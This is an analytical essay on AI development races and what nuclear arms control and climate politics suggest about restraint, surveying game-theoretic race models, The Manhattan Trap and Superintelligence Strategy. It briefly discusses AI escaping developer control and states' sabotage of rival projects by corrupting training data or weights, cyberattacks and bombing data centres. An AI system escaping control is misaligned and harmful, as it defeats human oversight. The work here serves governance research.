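In the model, teams cannot abstain and someone always builds the AI, so the model can only show how carelessly they build it. It also draws every team's ability from the same range. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Seventy-two evenly matched teams would be alarming, but if most of the programmes are weak, they should add much less danger.

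### Luck, secrecy and desperate laggards

In *Racing to the precipice* the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps most of the earlier structure for two states but makes winning a matter of probability. It calls a race decisive when a small lead in performance makes winning much more likely. In a very indecisive race, cutting corners barely improves a state's chances, so both states stay careful. As decisiveness rises, cutting corners helps more, and the race generally becomes more dangerous.

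Decisiveness is different from the size of the prize. The first superintelligence might give its owner world domination and still come from a project that had been in third place and got lucky. In the model, a large prize does less harm when nobody can tell which efforts will pay off. If the model is right, AI development should become riskier as the remaining steps become clearer, even if the prize stays the same.

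Luck also changes the effect of openness. States that can see each other's capabilities may discover that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and drop their precautions. The second effect is stronger in very decisive races, so openness makes disaster more likely than when each state knows only its own strength. In less decisive races, openness makes disaster less likely. In the high-enmity case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, the change comes at a decisiveness of 6 on their scale. Anyone advising states to share or hide information about AI capabilities would therefore need to estimate how decisive the race is, which is very hard to measure.

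The paper's example of dangerous secrecy is the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted of producing missiles in huge numbers but offered no proof, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to catch up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik is the opposite case, in which a public demonstration by a close competitor made Washington speed up. These historical examples are plausible illustrations, but one for each combination of secrecy and distance is too few to test the model.

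They also consider races in which the loser's project can cause a disaster too. Each state then has less control over the danger, and some of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival. Suppose both states contribute equally to safety, enmity is 0.9, and a state does not know its own capability. It then chooses only 55% of the safety it would choose if only the winner's project could cause a disaster, provided neither level of safety is at the maximum. AI seems closer to this case, since a losing project could also escape control.

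Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, add time to the model, which lets states wait. Two states learn about a technology at an uncertain pace. In each period, each state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to make, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or hold off. The more a state has learned, the more safely it can deploy a version of a given strength. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1, with e always below 1, so both states prefer losing to a disaster.

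Here the most dangerous competitor can be one that is behind but still has a chance of winning. If enmity is high and the laggard's less advanced technology has a fair chance of working, the laggard deploys early because it expects to lose otherwise. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to finish before the laggard causes a disaster. In that case, the laggard catching up would let both use a safer version. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is very weak, the laggard waits, and the danger rises when it catches up. Hatz, in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, summarises the paper as showing that closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, but that is true only when enmity is moderate or the laggard starts out very weak.

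Stafford and colleagues also find that making a technology safer can make a disaster more likely. In one calculation with fairly low enmity, both states deploy their most powerful version at every stage if the chance of disaster per attempt is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard waits. Above 20%, the leader waits too, and if the two draw level they use a safer version. Research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore remove their reason for caution. Below 17%, further safety improvements reduce the danger. The calculation assumes that the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium (equilibria are combinations of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy alone), so real rivals might do worse.

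People seem to behave somewhat like the desperate laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing with an opponent. Those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the pattern. The experiment is better evidence for the mechanism than for how governments would behave, because a government has advisers and would be putting a country at risk.

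In some models, a race can be avoided. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine technologies whose benefits are private and whose risks are widely shared. They find that a pact can sometimes enforce itself if the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact works in fewer situations when technological pre-eminence brings high rewards, because it then prevents a race only if the gap between the two is the right size. A model by RAND, an American research organisation, weighs the perceived benefit of being first to reach artificial general intelligence against dangers that include loss of control and war. It suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development.

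### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* makes the best-known case for trying to win the race. He thinks superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, so an authoritarian government must not get it first. *The Manhattan Trap* quotes his prediction that those who have it "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". He also takes loss of control seriously, and argues that a comfortable lead is the best protection against it. If the United States and its allies were a year or two ahead, they could use some of that time to make their systems safe, but with a lead of only a month or two they could not slow down. They could also use their stronger position to offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for not building their own superintelligence.

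*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the general racing position as a policy with two parts. Under it, a government avoids rules or voluntary limits that slow its own developers, and tries to slow its competitors. Export controls on advanced chips belong to the second part, since they could lengthen a country's lead without making its own developers less careful.

*Racing to the precipice* gives some support to the argument that a longer lead makes a race safer. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to the maximum. When luck can also decide the race, the effect of a longer lead depends on how the laggard responds. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a longer lead makes the world safer if it persuades the rival to give up, but more dangerous if it leaves the rival frightened and still able to gamble. A leader with time to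 work on safety may also not use it that way. A government that believes a rival is catching up, or a company with impatient investors, may use the time to get further ahead.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman argue that a race defeats its own purpose. For the sake of argument, they accept Aschenbrenner's premises that the first superintelligence would be militarily decisive, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival.

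If so, a rival with nuclear weapons would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because a decisive advantage would have to include the ability to defeat nuclear retaliation. The rival could avoid attacking only under one of three conditions. It might not have realised what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no competitor. It might not know how far the project had got, but data centres, power use and the movements of researchers are hard to hide. Or it might think it could still win, which requires a close race with no spare time for safety. The last condition is a problem for Aschenbrenner, because a lead long enough to leave time for safety may also provoke an attack.

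Loss of control raises a similar difficulty. The first superintelligence could probably overpower every rival state and every rival AI only if it improved very fast. If progress were gradual, rivals would see it coming and either catch up or intervene. But very fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the system, and methods that worked on an earlier version might fail on a much stronger one. In the worked example, q therefore tends to be large when V and L are large, so it would be a mistake to raise the estimate of the prize without also raising the estimate of the danger.

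Whoever controlled such a system would have a decisive advantage over fellow citizens as well as foreigners. Katzke and Futerman doubt that liberal democracy would survive if a company, a project leader or part of the security establishment held that much power. They think a race increases the danger because it demands speed and secrecy. An American victory might therefore fail to protect liberal democracy, which the racers say they want to defend.

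From these dangers they conclude that the race is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back if the other does, but builds if the other builds. They give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America does not, which it regards as equally terrible. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If an agreement with inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, the same government would hold back without becoming more altruistic.

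The conclusion follows for states that want only to survive, which in the worked example means that V is zero. It is less secure if a government also wants the advantage for its own sake. With L at 40, C at 200 and q at 0.10, a state with V at zero will abstain only if it thinks the chance that its rival will abstain is above 47%. If V is 20, that chance must be above 90%. If V is 40, building is the better choice even when the rival is certain to abstain.

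Katzke and Futerman argue that inspections need not be perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race that a modest degree of trust is enough. But in all three versions of the example, joint restraint yields 0 and a joint race yields −38. The versions differ in the reward for building alone. The claim that imperfect inspection is enough therefore holds only if governments have little desire for the prize, or if the prize is too dangerous to be worth having even for a state with no competitor.

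The paper is probably right that governments would find superintelligence far less attractive if they accepted all three dangers. But those are strong assumptions, and a government may pursue powerful AI without believing them. It may expect gradual gains in industry, intelligence work and weapons, none of which would provoke a desperate attack. The paper says little about this more ordinary competition, and it says that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed.

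Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because transparency conflicts with security. Inspectors must see enough to be sure that a state is complying, but not so much that they learn how to defeat it. This conflict is worst when a technology's civilian and military forms look alike and it is already used throughout the economy and the armed forces. General AI fits that description, but Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to use much less computing power.

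*The Manhattan Trap* treats the problem of distinguishing military from civilian uses as mostly solved in the case of superintelligence. The separation may be less clean than that, because a company can develop a general model for ordinary customers and then keep improving it in the same buildings. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) is more pessimistic and argues that traditional arms control does not suit artificial general intelligence. It proposes other arrangements, including an "AI cartel" to distinguish military from civilian uses, which would itself be a large task.

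### Sabotage as deterrence

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang start from much the same fear of attack, but they expect that fear to keep the peace. They have little faith in a voluntary moratorium because militaries "desire precisely these hazardous capabilities", so the danger is part of what makes AI a prize. They are just as doubtful about an American project to win outright. If one state came close to superintelligence, they argue, its rivals would be in danger whether that state lost control of the system or kept it, so they would disable the project before it was finished. A state that foresaw this would not make the attempt.

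*Superintelligence Strategy* calls the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed. Rivals could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt training data or model weights, then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems and power plants, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and would not keep out hackers or disloyal staff. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this situation, even without a treaty.

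In the worked example, the threat of sabotage can deter a lone builder. Suppose a rival can wreck the builder's project before it brings success or catastrophe, and that the builder wastes 10 on a wrecked project. The builder's expected gain of 16 becomes a loss if the chance of successful sabotage is above about 62%. At a 70% chance, the rival expects to lose 16.8 if it tries sabotage and 38 if it joins the race, so it will prefer sabotage unless it expects to lose more than about 21 from retaliation.

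That last figure could easily be too low, since retaliation might mean a war between nuclear powers, and this is the scheme's main weakness. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to respond to a nuclear attack, which nobody could overlook, but under mutual sabotage it has to act first, against an unfinished project, on intelligence that may be wrong. If it waits too long, the rival may already have its decisive system, but acting too early may mean bombing a data centre that was only serving ordinary customers, or starting the war it hoped to avoid. Katzke and Futerman warn that a frightened state might also gamble on the fighting staying limited.

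Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recognise much of this and say the stalemate will need maintenance. They want rivals to agree in advance on which kinds of attack count as more serious, to place data centres far from cities and to allow inspections that can tell a dangerous project from everyday services. Most of these measures require cooperation that deterrence was supposed to make unnecessary. Their advice on covert attacks is also hard to reconcile with their insistence that each side must know the other is ready to strike. They see an advantage in sabotage that passes for an ordinary software fault, but a government that blames the damage on a fault learns nothing about its rival's willingness to attack.

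Iran has used drones against data centres, an example that Clancy and Naugle (2026) cite in *AI Sovereignty* as one way for a state to damage an adversary's AI capacity. This is evidence that data centres are feasible targets, but it does not show that fear of such attacks would make a great power give up a project it thought its future depended on.

Even if the threat of sabotage worked perfectly, it would apply only to a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also urge states to compete by making more chips at home, adopting AI weapons and using AI throughout their economies. A government could follow that advice without provoking sabotage, but each improvement would still pressure its rivals to keep up. It would be hard to judge when ordinary competition had become a bid for dominance, and rival governments would have strong reasons to disagree.

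## Nuclear weapons: a danger to all that gave its owners power

In the mid-1940s, governments faced a choice much like the one in these models. The United States was about to have a weapon of unmatched power, the Soviet Union had good reason to want one, and scientists warned that a race between them would endanger everyone. American officials discussed giving the weapon up, and in June 1946 their government formally offered to do so. Zaidi and Dafoe regard this as a rare case in which influential people in the only country with a technology seriously considered surrendering it (*International Control of Powerful Technology*, 2021).

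### From Bohr's warning to a United Nations commission

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr raised the problem with Winston Churchill in May 1944 and with Franklin Roosevelt in August, about a year before the first atomic test. He urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and to start talks on international control, meaning binding rules between countries for atomic weapons and the science and materials behind them. His July 1944 memorandum did not specify how anyone would check compliance or what would happen to existing plants. Neither leader took his advice.

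That September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of America's wartime science, told Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, that another country could catch up within four years. They did not think the United States could monopolise the raw materials. They recommended sharing the science with all countries, keeping only military and manufacturing details secret, and creating an international body for inspections. Their estimate was good, since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test.

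By November 1945, after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, Bush had worked out a plan in stages. Countries would first open their basic research to one another's scientists, then admit inspectors and gradually exchange information about raw materials and plants. Finally, the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses. James Byrnes, the Secretary of State, had earlier taken a harder line towards Moscow, but he adopted a version of Bush's plan after realising that the bomb was not helping him negotiate with the Soviets.

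In December, American diplomats took a looser version to Moscow that let later stages begin before earlier ones had finished. Stalin agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission to study the problem, and the General Assembly set it up in January 1946.

### Who would have given up what, and when

A State Department committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal produced the most detailed American plan in March 1946. Its consultants, who included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, did not think inspectors alone could stop nations from cheating. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all raw materials for bombs and run every activity with a possible military use. Countries could still do peaceful research and generate electricity with fuel from the authority. The United States would hand over its bombs and plants in phases, but only once the authority existed.

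The authority would also spread its plants across many countries, so that no state would be far ahead of the others if the arrangement collapsed. The plan thus tried to deal with relative gain directly, both while states shared the prize and if the agreement failed. But the consultants wrongly assumed that they could "denature" the fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the commission, presented an altered version on 14 June 1946. Lewis-Jones quotes him telling the delegates, "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead". Acheson and Lilienthal's report had deliberately avoided enforcement. Baruch added specific penalties for violations, such as owning bombs illegally, and wanted to stop any country from using its United Nations veto to escape them, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.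 Zaidi and Dafoe write that the penalties could have included atomic attack. Baruch's version would also have returned mining and refining to private industry.

The order of the steps mattered as much as the penalties. Baruch insisted on starting with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have revealed Soviet secrets before the United States gave up anything comparable. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the United States would guarantee to eliminate its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could abandon the process partway through and lose little.

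Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that all states ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect, which at that point meant destroying American ones. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would apply to all atomic matters. Baruch's plan would have let the United States keep its bombs until everyone else was under control, while Gromyko's would have disarmed it before it could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own.

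The Soviet papers in the Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, paid careful attention to the Soviet position in the talks without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable. On 31 December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Other governments understood the abstentions as a veto, since control without the Soviet Union would have been pointless. Moscow's stated reason, according to OSTI's *International Control*, was that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. Debate continued into 1948, though by early 1947 nobody expected it to succeed.

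Both countries had kept working on bombs during the talks. The world had fewer than 20 atomic weapons in 1947, more than 100 in 1949 and more than 10,000 by 1959.

### What defeated the plan

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure overdetermined, meaning it had more than enough causes. They also warn against drawing too much from how a single episode ended, and suggest looking instead at how people reasoned and behaved during it.

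The bomb's value affected what governments were willing to offer, and neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was willing to go without one while the other had it. Byrnes became more cooperative when the weapon seemed to be bringing him little. The United States was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it refused to give up its atomic deterrent without controls it considered adequate. The destruction of Hiroshima led the Soviet government to speed up its own bomb project.

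There is just as much evidence of distrust. In February and March 1946, while Acheson's consultants were at work, the public learned of a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to leave Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. By the middle of the year American officials had lost whatever hope they had in the talks and continued them for propaganda. Soviet officials also wanted propaganda, and information about the American programme.

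The distrust between the two sides is hard to separate from the value of the bomb, although distrust alone could have wrecked an agreement even about something useless. Each side feared that the other would secretly keep or acquire a weapon that could decide a war. As in the worked example, doubt about a rival's restraint mattered because a side that was left behind would lose a lot.

Inspection was also difficult, as the consultants had recognised, but the talks failed before anyone could find out whether inspectors could have done the job. The public argument was largely about the veto, which Zaidi and Dafoe think probably had no strategic value. If a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, whatever the voting rules were.

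Governments also disagreed about how serious the danger was. Many Americans believed in 1945 and 1946 that another major war would wipe out cities and kill millions, but with so few bombs it was reasonable to doubt that the weapons threatened the whole species. President Truman was only half persuaded of the need for radical measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered them. Uncertainty about the danger may explain part of the failure in 1946. It explains much less of what followed, because the hydrogen bomb removed most of the doubt in the 1950s, yet the arsenals grew faster than ever.

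Uchaev and Kvartalnov explain the failure of the 1940s differently. They trace policy makers' tendency to "eternalize" the bomb to a system of sovereign states built on the assumption of an indefinite future. A warning that humanity's time may be running out calls that system into question. Their explanation fits the boldness of the American plans, which would have intruded on national territory far more than the United Nations Charter did. It explains less well why the two governments argued so hard about who would disarm first.

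### How the bomb became locked in

Matthew Rendall, a political scientist at the University of Nottingham, tries to explain why states built the bomb and why they still have it. His article *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), in the *European Journal of International Relations*, builds on Sears's work. A technology is locked in when it has become too costly or too embedded to give up, even once people recognise its danger.

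Rendall begins with the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, governments could stop it fairly easily, but they do not yet agree that it is dangerous enough to stop. By the time they do, institutions and careers depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes how groups with an interest in the technology's survival then obstruct effective control. In Rendall's account, the bomb followed this course. The best time to stop it was in the 1940s, when Truman was unsure and Stalin uninterested. Later leaders understood the danger better, but they inherited alliances and armed forces that relied on the bomb.

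*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) describes nuclear weapons as part of a large system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs, which a country would have to take apart to make disarmament last. Even weak early agreements can become hard to change. Florian Rabitz, a political scientist at Vilnius University, argues that uncertainty and unequal capabilities prevent robust international rules while a technology is new, and that by the time cooperation becomes easier, states are less able and less willing to depart from the rules they already have.

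This part of Rendall's argument depends on the technology being useful to somebody. If people waited for better evidence about an asteroid, no group with an interest in keeping the asteroid would form in the meantime.

Deterrence replaces a frequent harm with a rare and much larger one. Great powers fought each other about twice a century on average in the modern era, but have not done so since 1945. Many people credit nuclear weapons, although Rendall (2022), in *Nuclear war as a predictable surprise*, notes that the long peace might be chance. He thinks the annual risk of nuclear war is probably closer to one in a hundred than one in a million. At a steady 1% a year, the chance of a nuclear war is about 4% in a four-year presidential term, 63% in a century and 95% in three centuries. At that rate, each president can reasonably expect to leave office before a nuclear war, even though one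 is almost certain eventually.

People tend to neglect dangers of this kind. They judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, and few people alive remember Hiroshima. Years without a disaster can also make existing practice seem safe, much as successful flights made NASA officials worry less about flaws in the space shuttle before the loss of *Challenger*. Rendall compares nuclear war in this respect with asteroids and pandemics, so part of his explanation has nothing to do with a prize. Governments also prepared badly for Covid-19, from which they had little to gain.

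Deterrence is distinctive because the living get the benefits, including higher status, while later generations bear much of the expected harm. Rendall calls it a "front-loaded good", a term he takes from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner's work on fossil fuels. In *Nuclear weapons and intergenerational exploitation*, he says that it gives the living "a better chance of dying in bed".

Rendall does not claim that voters gamble in this way deliberately, and surveys suggest that they do not. In two online surveys in 2018, Americans put the chance of a nuclear attack affecting them in their lifetimes at close to 50%. In three Russian surveys between 2015 and 2018, at least three-quarters of respondents said that nuclear war with NATO would lead to human extinction. Yet by mid-2022, months after Russia invaded Ukraine, inflation was by far Americans' leading concern. When researchers in the 1980s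 asked Americans why they had not named nuclear war as the country's most important problem, the most common answer was that it was something to worry about in the distant future. Rendall acknowledges that polls may exaggerate the fear. In one study, 80% of Europeans agreed at least partly that they were frightened of nuclear war, but 39% agreed at least partly that they had never seriously worried about it.

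The surveys also support the idea that people respond to a shared danger by focusing on their rivals. Americans who see a greater threat of nuclear attack more strongly favour keeping nuclear weapons, and Russians have regarded the United States as the main source of the danger since at least the late 1990s. The philosopher Jeff McMahan noticed something similar during the Cold War. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986), he suggested, as what he called a crude generalisation, that opponents of the weapons feared nuclear war more than they feared the Soviets, while supporters feared the Soviets more.

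The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* disputes that nuclear war is only a matter of time. It argues that the probabilities in human affairs depend on one another, and that we owe later generations roughly equal chances of survival, not a world without risk. The first point affects the arithmetic. If the annual risk started at 1% and halved every ten years, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be only about 18%. Rendall's conclusion therefore holds only if the risk stays high or falls too slowly. He says that stable peace or new technology could solve the problem, and he wants governments to buy time for that, but he complains that few are trying.

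Rendall's explanation partly overlaps with the prize argument. A lower chance of major war also benefits the rival, so it is not purely a relative gain. Two states could therefore remain dependent on nuclear weapons even if neither hoped to get ahead, because both valued the present calm. Rivalry would still have been needed to build the arsenals, and it gives each side a reason not to disarm first.

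### How far lock-in applies to AI

Rendall is more cautious about AI than about cooling the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere. Governments would have to keep spraying for a century or more. This might let them keep burning fossil fuels until a war or pandemic interrupted the spraying and temperatures soared. Like the danger of nuclear deterrence, this one lasts as long as people depend on the arrangement. Nick Bostrom calls this a state risk.

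Rendall doubts the usual view that superintelligence poses what Bostrom calls a transition risk. On that view, people would face the danger once, while learning to make such a system safe, and if they succeeded, later generations would not inherit it. Drawing on a comparison by Simon Friederich and Leonard Dung, Rendall suggests that making AI follow human intentions may be less like curing polio than like curing all disease, and that a solution might stop working as systems changed.

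He also borrows an image from Yudkowsky and Soares, in which AI companies climb a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money as the last. Nobody knows which rung is the top one, but if anyone reaches it, the ladder explodes and kills everyone. One more rung can always look worth the risk to someone who cares mostly about the near future.

Like the nuclear case, the ladder involves the temptation to accept a small risk again and again, but it doesn't shift the risk to later generations, at least if the top rung is near. A president who expected an AI catastrophe within ten years could not assume that it would happen to somebody else. The risk per step may also grow as the systems become more capable, whereas Rendall assumes a roughly constant risk for nuclear weapons. The Collingridge dilemma seems to fit AI better than either the repeated small risk or the shift to later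 generations, because companies and public services are coming to rely on the technology while experts still disagree about the worst dangers.

### What arms control left in place

States agreed on restraint after 1946, sometimes at the height of the Cold War, so a strategic prize does not make restraint impossible.

| Agreement | What it restricted | What the nuclear-armed states kept |
|---|---|---|
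| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Their arsenals, and underground tests to improve them |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | The spread of nuclear weapons to more states | Their arsenals |
| SALT I agreements (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles, and missile defences | Existing launchers, and the freedom to put more warheads on each missile |
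| INF Treaty (1987) | All American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Longer-range missiles, and weapons on ships and aircraft |
| START I (1991) and New START (2010) | Deployed long-range weapons | Enough weapons to destroy the other side |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (1996) | All nuclear test explosions | Their arsenals; the treaty has never come into force |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Any possession or use by its members | Everything, since none of them joined |

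The 1963 treaty stopped most of the radioactive fallout from its signatories' tests. Fallout was a by-product of the weapons and made nobody stronger, so the superpowers could give it up and continue testing underground.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty divided its members into those that had already tested a weapon and those that had not. As Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* explains, the first group promised not to share the technology, and the second promised not to acquire weapons and accepted safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear states also promised to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards disarmament, but set no deadline. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of weapons because both benefited from doing so.

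The prize argument is less able to explain why some countries renounced the bomb. Sweden and Switzerland considered building one in the 1950s and 1960s, but decided that the moral, political and security drawbacks outweighed any military value or prestige. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. A state can evidently refuse a strategic prize, or even give one up. But none of these countries was a great power facing an equal, and no great power has ever given up its whole arsenal. Many of the other countries that chose not to build a bomb were protected by a nuclear-armed ally.

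Under the agreements of 1972, the superpowers accepted more limits on themselves, especially on missile defence. The SALT talks did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals, as ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* notes, but they prepared the way for treaties that did. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 today. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that once a state is sure it can retaliate after a surprise attack, extra weapons add little to its strength, so it can trade them away and keep the main benefit. This helps explain why nuclear states could accept such cuts.

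Leaders' beliefs also mattered. Rendall attributes Mikhail Gorbachev's overtures to the West partly to economic problems and partly to deep concern about nuclear war. A leader who took the common danger seriously could therefore achieve a great deal, even while his country held nuclear weapons. But both countries could do without the missiles that Gorbachev and Ronald Reagan agreed in 1987 to scrap. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear case of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that they could not readily replace.

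The 2017 treaty sought a complete ban on nuclear weapons, which earlier treaties had avoided. More than 120 states voted for it, none of which had nuclear weapons. In *Post-nuclear worldmaking and counter-hegemony*, Vaughan considers political work around the treaty a useful first step that gives little idea of what a disarmed world would look like. The treaty can make nuclear weapons less respectable but cannot make the states that have them give them up.

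Some of the earlier restraint has disappeared. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and the INF Treaty in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating the INF Treaty. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the world's two largest arsenals. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires the great powers to give up the least, is still in force.

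### Where AI resembles the bomb and where it does not

People who wanted to regulate AI soon turned to nuclear institutions for models. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested an equivalent of the American agency that regulates nuclear power plants. Both agencies were set up in a world where the great powers kept their bombs. The idea closest to the 1946 plan is an international monopoly on advanced AI, which *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* considers as a last alternative.

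Nuclear weapons and AI are most alike in how governments and experts talk about them. *Apocalyptic imaginaries* finds that people describe both nuclear weapons and military AI either as potentially catastrophic super weapons or as essential to national survival, while efforts to regulate them stall. Both technologies also grew out of fast-moving science whose effects were hard to foresee, and countries competed over both from the start.

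Nuclear technology and AI differ greatly in their civilian value. In the 1940s people hoped that atomic energy would bring cheap electricity and new medicines, but its economic worth was still unclear and only a few places used it. AI is already a major economic technology, and its civilian and military uses are harder to separate than reactors and bombs. The AI prize is therefore harder to give up than the nuclear one, even though some of the benefit spreads to other countries.

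There may also be no point at which a state has enough AI. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious plateau in its strategic value, and without one, each side would have less reason to trade away AI capability than the superpowers had to trade away surplus missiles.

The harm from AI is less visible than the harm from nuclear weapons. Everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima, while Zaidi and Dafoe describe the accidents that AI researchers fear as subtle, dependent on theory or "fantastic seeming". That should make agreement harder, although clear evidence of harm was not enough to produce agreement in 1946. The ruins of Hiroshima also showed how powerful the weapon was, which made the Soviet government hurry to build its own. A disaster caused by an AI system that had escaped its developers might frighten governments without making them want such a system. If people had used the system as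 a weapon and it had worked, other governments could want one too, as the Soviet government did in 1945.

Restraint would also be harder to check with AI. States can detect one another's nuclear tests from a distance and can control the supply of nuclear materials without disrupting much other industry. CyberScoop describes data and algorithms as essentially impossible to control. Only a handful of companies make the chips that the most advanced models need, but far more businesses want those chips than ever wanted uranium.

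Ownership may matter most. In 1946 the American government could offer to transfer its plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford because it controlled and paid for the whole enterprise. Private companies build most advanced AI, so a president who wanted to hand it to an international authority would first have to take it from them. Even when the atomic industry barely existed, Baruch changed his government's plan so that it left more of the industry in private hands.

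## Fossil fuels: a slow danger that powers economies

Coal, oil and gas supply roughly four-fifths of the world's energy. They move lorries, heat homes, make steel and fertiliser, and generate more than half of all electricity. Burning them, together with making cement, released about 38 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, more than in any earlier year. According to the UN's *CSM 2025 Progress Report* (2026), total greenhouse gas emissions also reached a new high, in the hottest decade on record. Governments agreed in the 1992 United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change that these gases were dangerous, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions have grown by more than half since then.

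### A benefit that everyone uses

Lock-in has a much broader base with fossil fuels than with nuclear weapons. A fairly small number of soldiers, officials and contractors look after a nuclear arsenal. A government that scrapped its warheads might alarm its generals and allies, but people would drive to work as usual. If it doubled the price of petrol, nearly every voter would notice within a week, steelmakers would warn of losing orders to foreign competitors, and mining towns would fear for their jobs.

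Armed forces also defend the use of fossil fuels, because warships, tanks and jets run on oil. McLaren and Corry (2023) report in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* that armed forces tend to cut emissions only in ways that preserve military effectiveness and defence profits.

Burning fossil fuels produces both the energy and the carbon dioxide, so they meet the first condition for a strategic prize. They only partly meet the condition of relative gain. Cheap coal can help a country's factories undersell foreign ones, and oil exports bring in money and influence. But heating homes in one country takes nothing from its neighbours, and most of the benefit of fossil fuels would remain if every country had it equally. Fossil fuels are therefore a weaker strategic prize than nuclear weapons, though in some ways harder to give up.

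The harm from fossil fuels also builds up gradually, as each tonne of carbon dioxide adds a little to the warming. A country that halves its emissions therefore reduces the danger, while one that halves a large nuclear arsenal may still be able to destroy its enemies. Because partial restraint achieves more with fossil fuels, agreement ought to be easier. But a country responsible for 2% of emissions would pay the whole cost of ending them, while the other 98% would continue.

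### Climate change in the Security Council

Governments that wanted to treat climate change as a threat to everyone took it to the UN Security Council, which can make decisions on peace and war that bind all UN members. Britain called the Council's first debate on climate change in April 2007. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, said the issue was "our collective security" and not narrow national security, according to the UN (2007).

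China replied that the Council lacked the expertise and broad membership to deal with the climate. Pakistan, speaking for a large group of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on the work of other UN bodies. Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, wanted the Council to keep the matter under review, because climate change threatened small islands as much as guns and bombs threatened large nations. Ghana's delegate asked how Africa could fight climate change without giving up the 8% annual growth it needed to reduce poverty, a goal that had little to do with getting ahead of a rival.

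Pacific states kept up the pressure, proposing a resolution that the General Assembly adopted in 2009, according to Climate Diplomacy. It asked the Secretary-General for a comprehensive report. In July 2011 the Security Council agreed on a statement that climate change could, "in the long-run", aggravate certain existing threats to peace. At the meeting where the Council agreed on the statement, the Secretary-General had said that climate change was itself a threat to peace, the UN reported.

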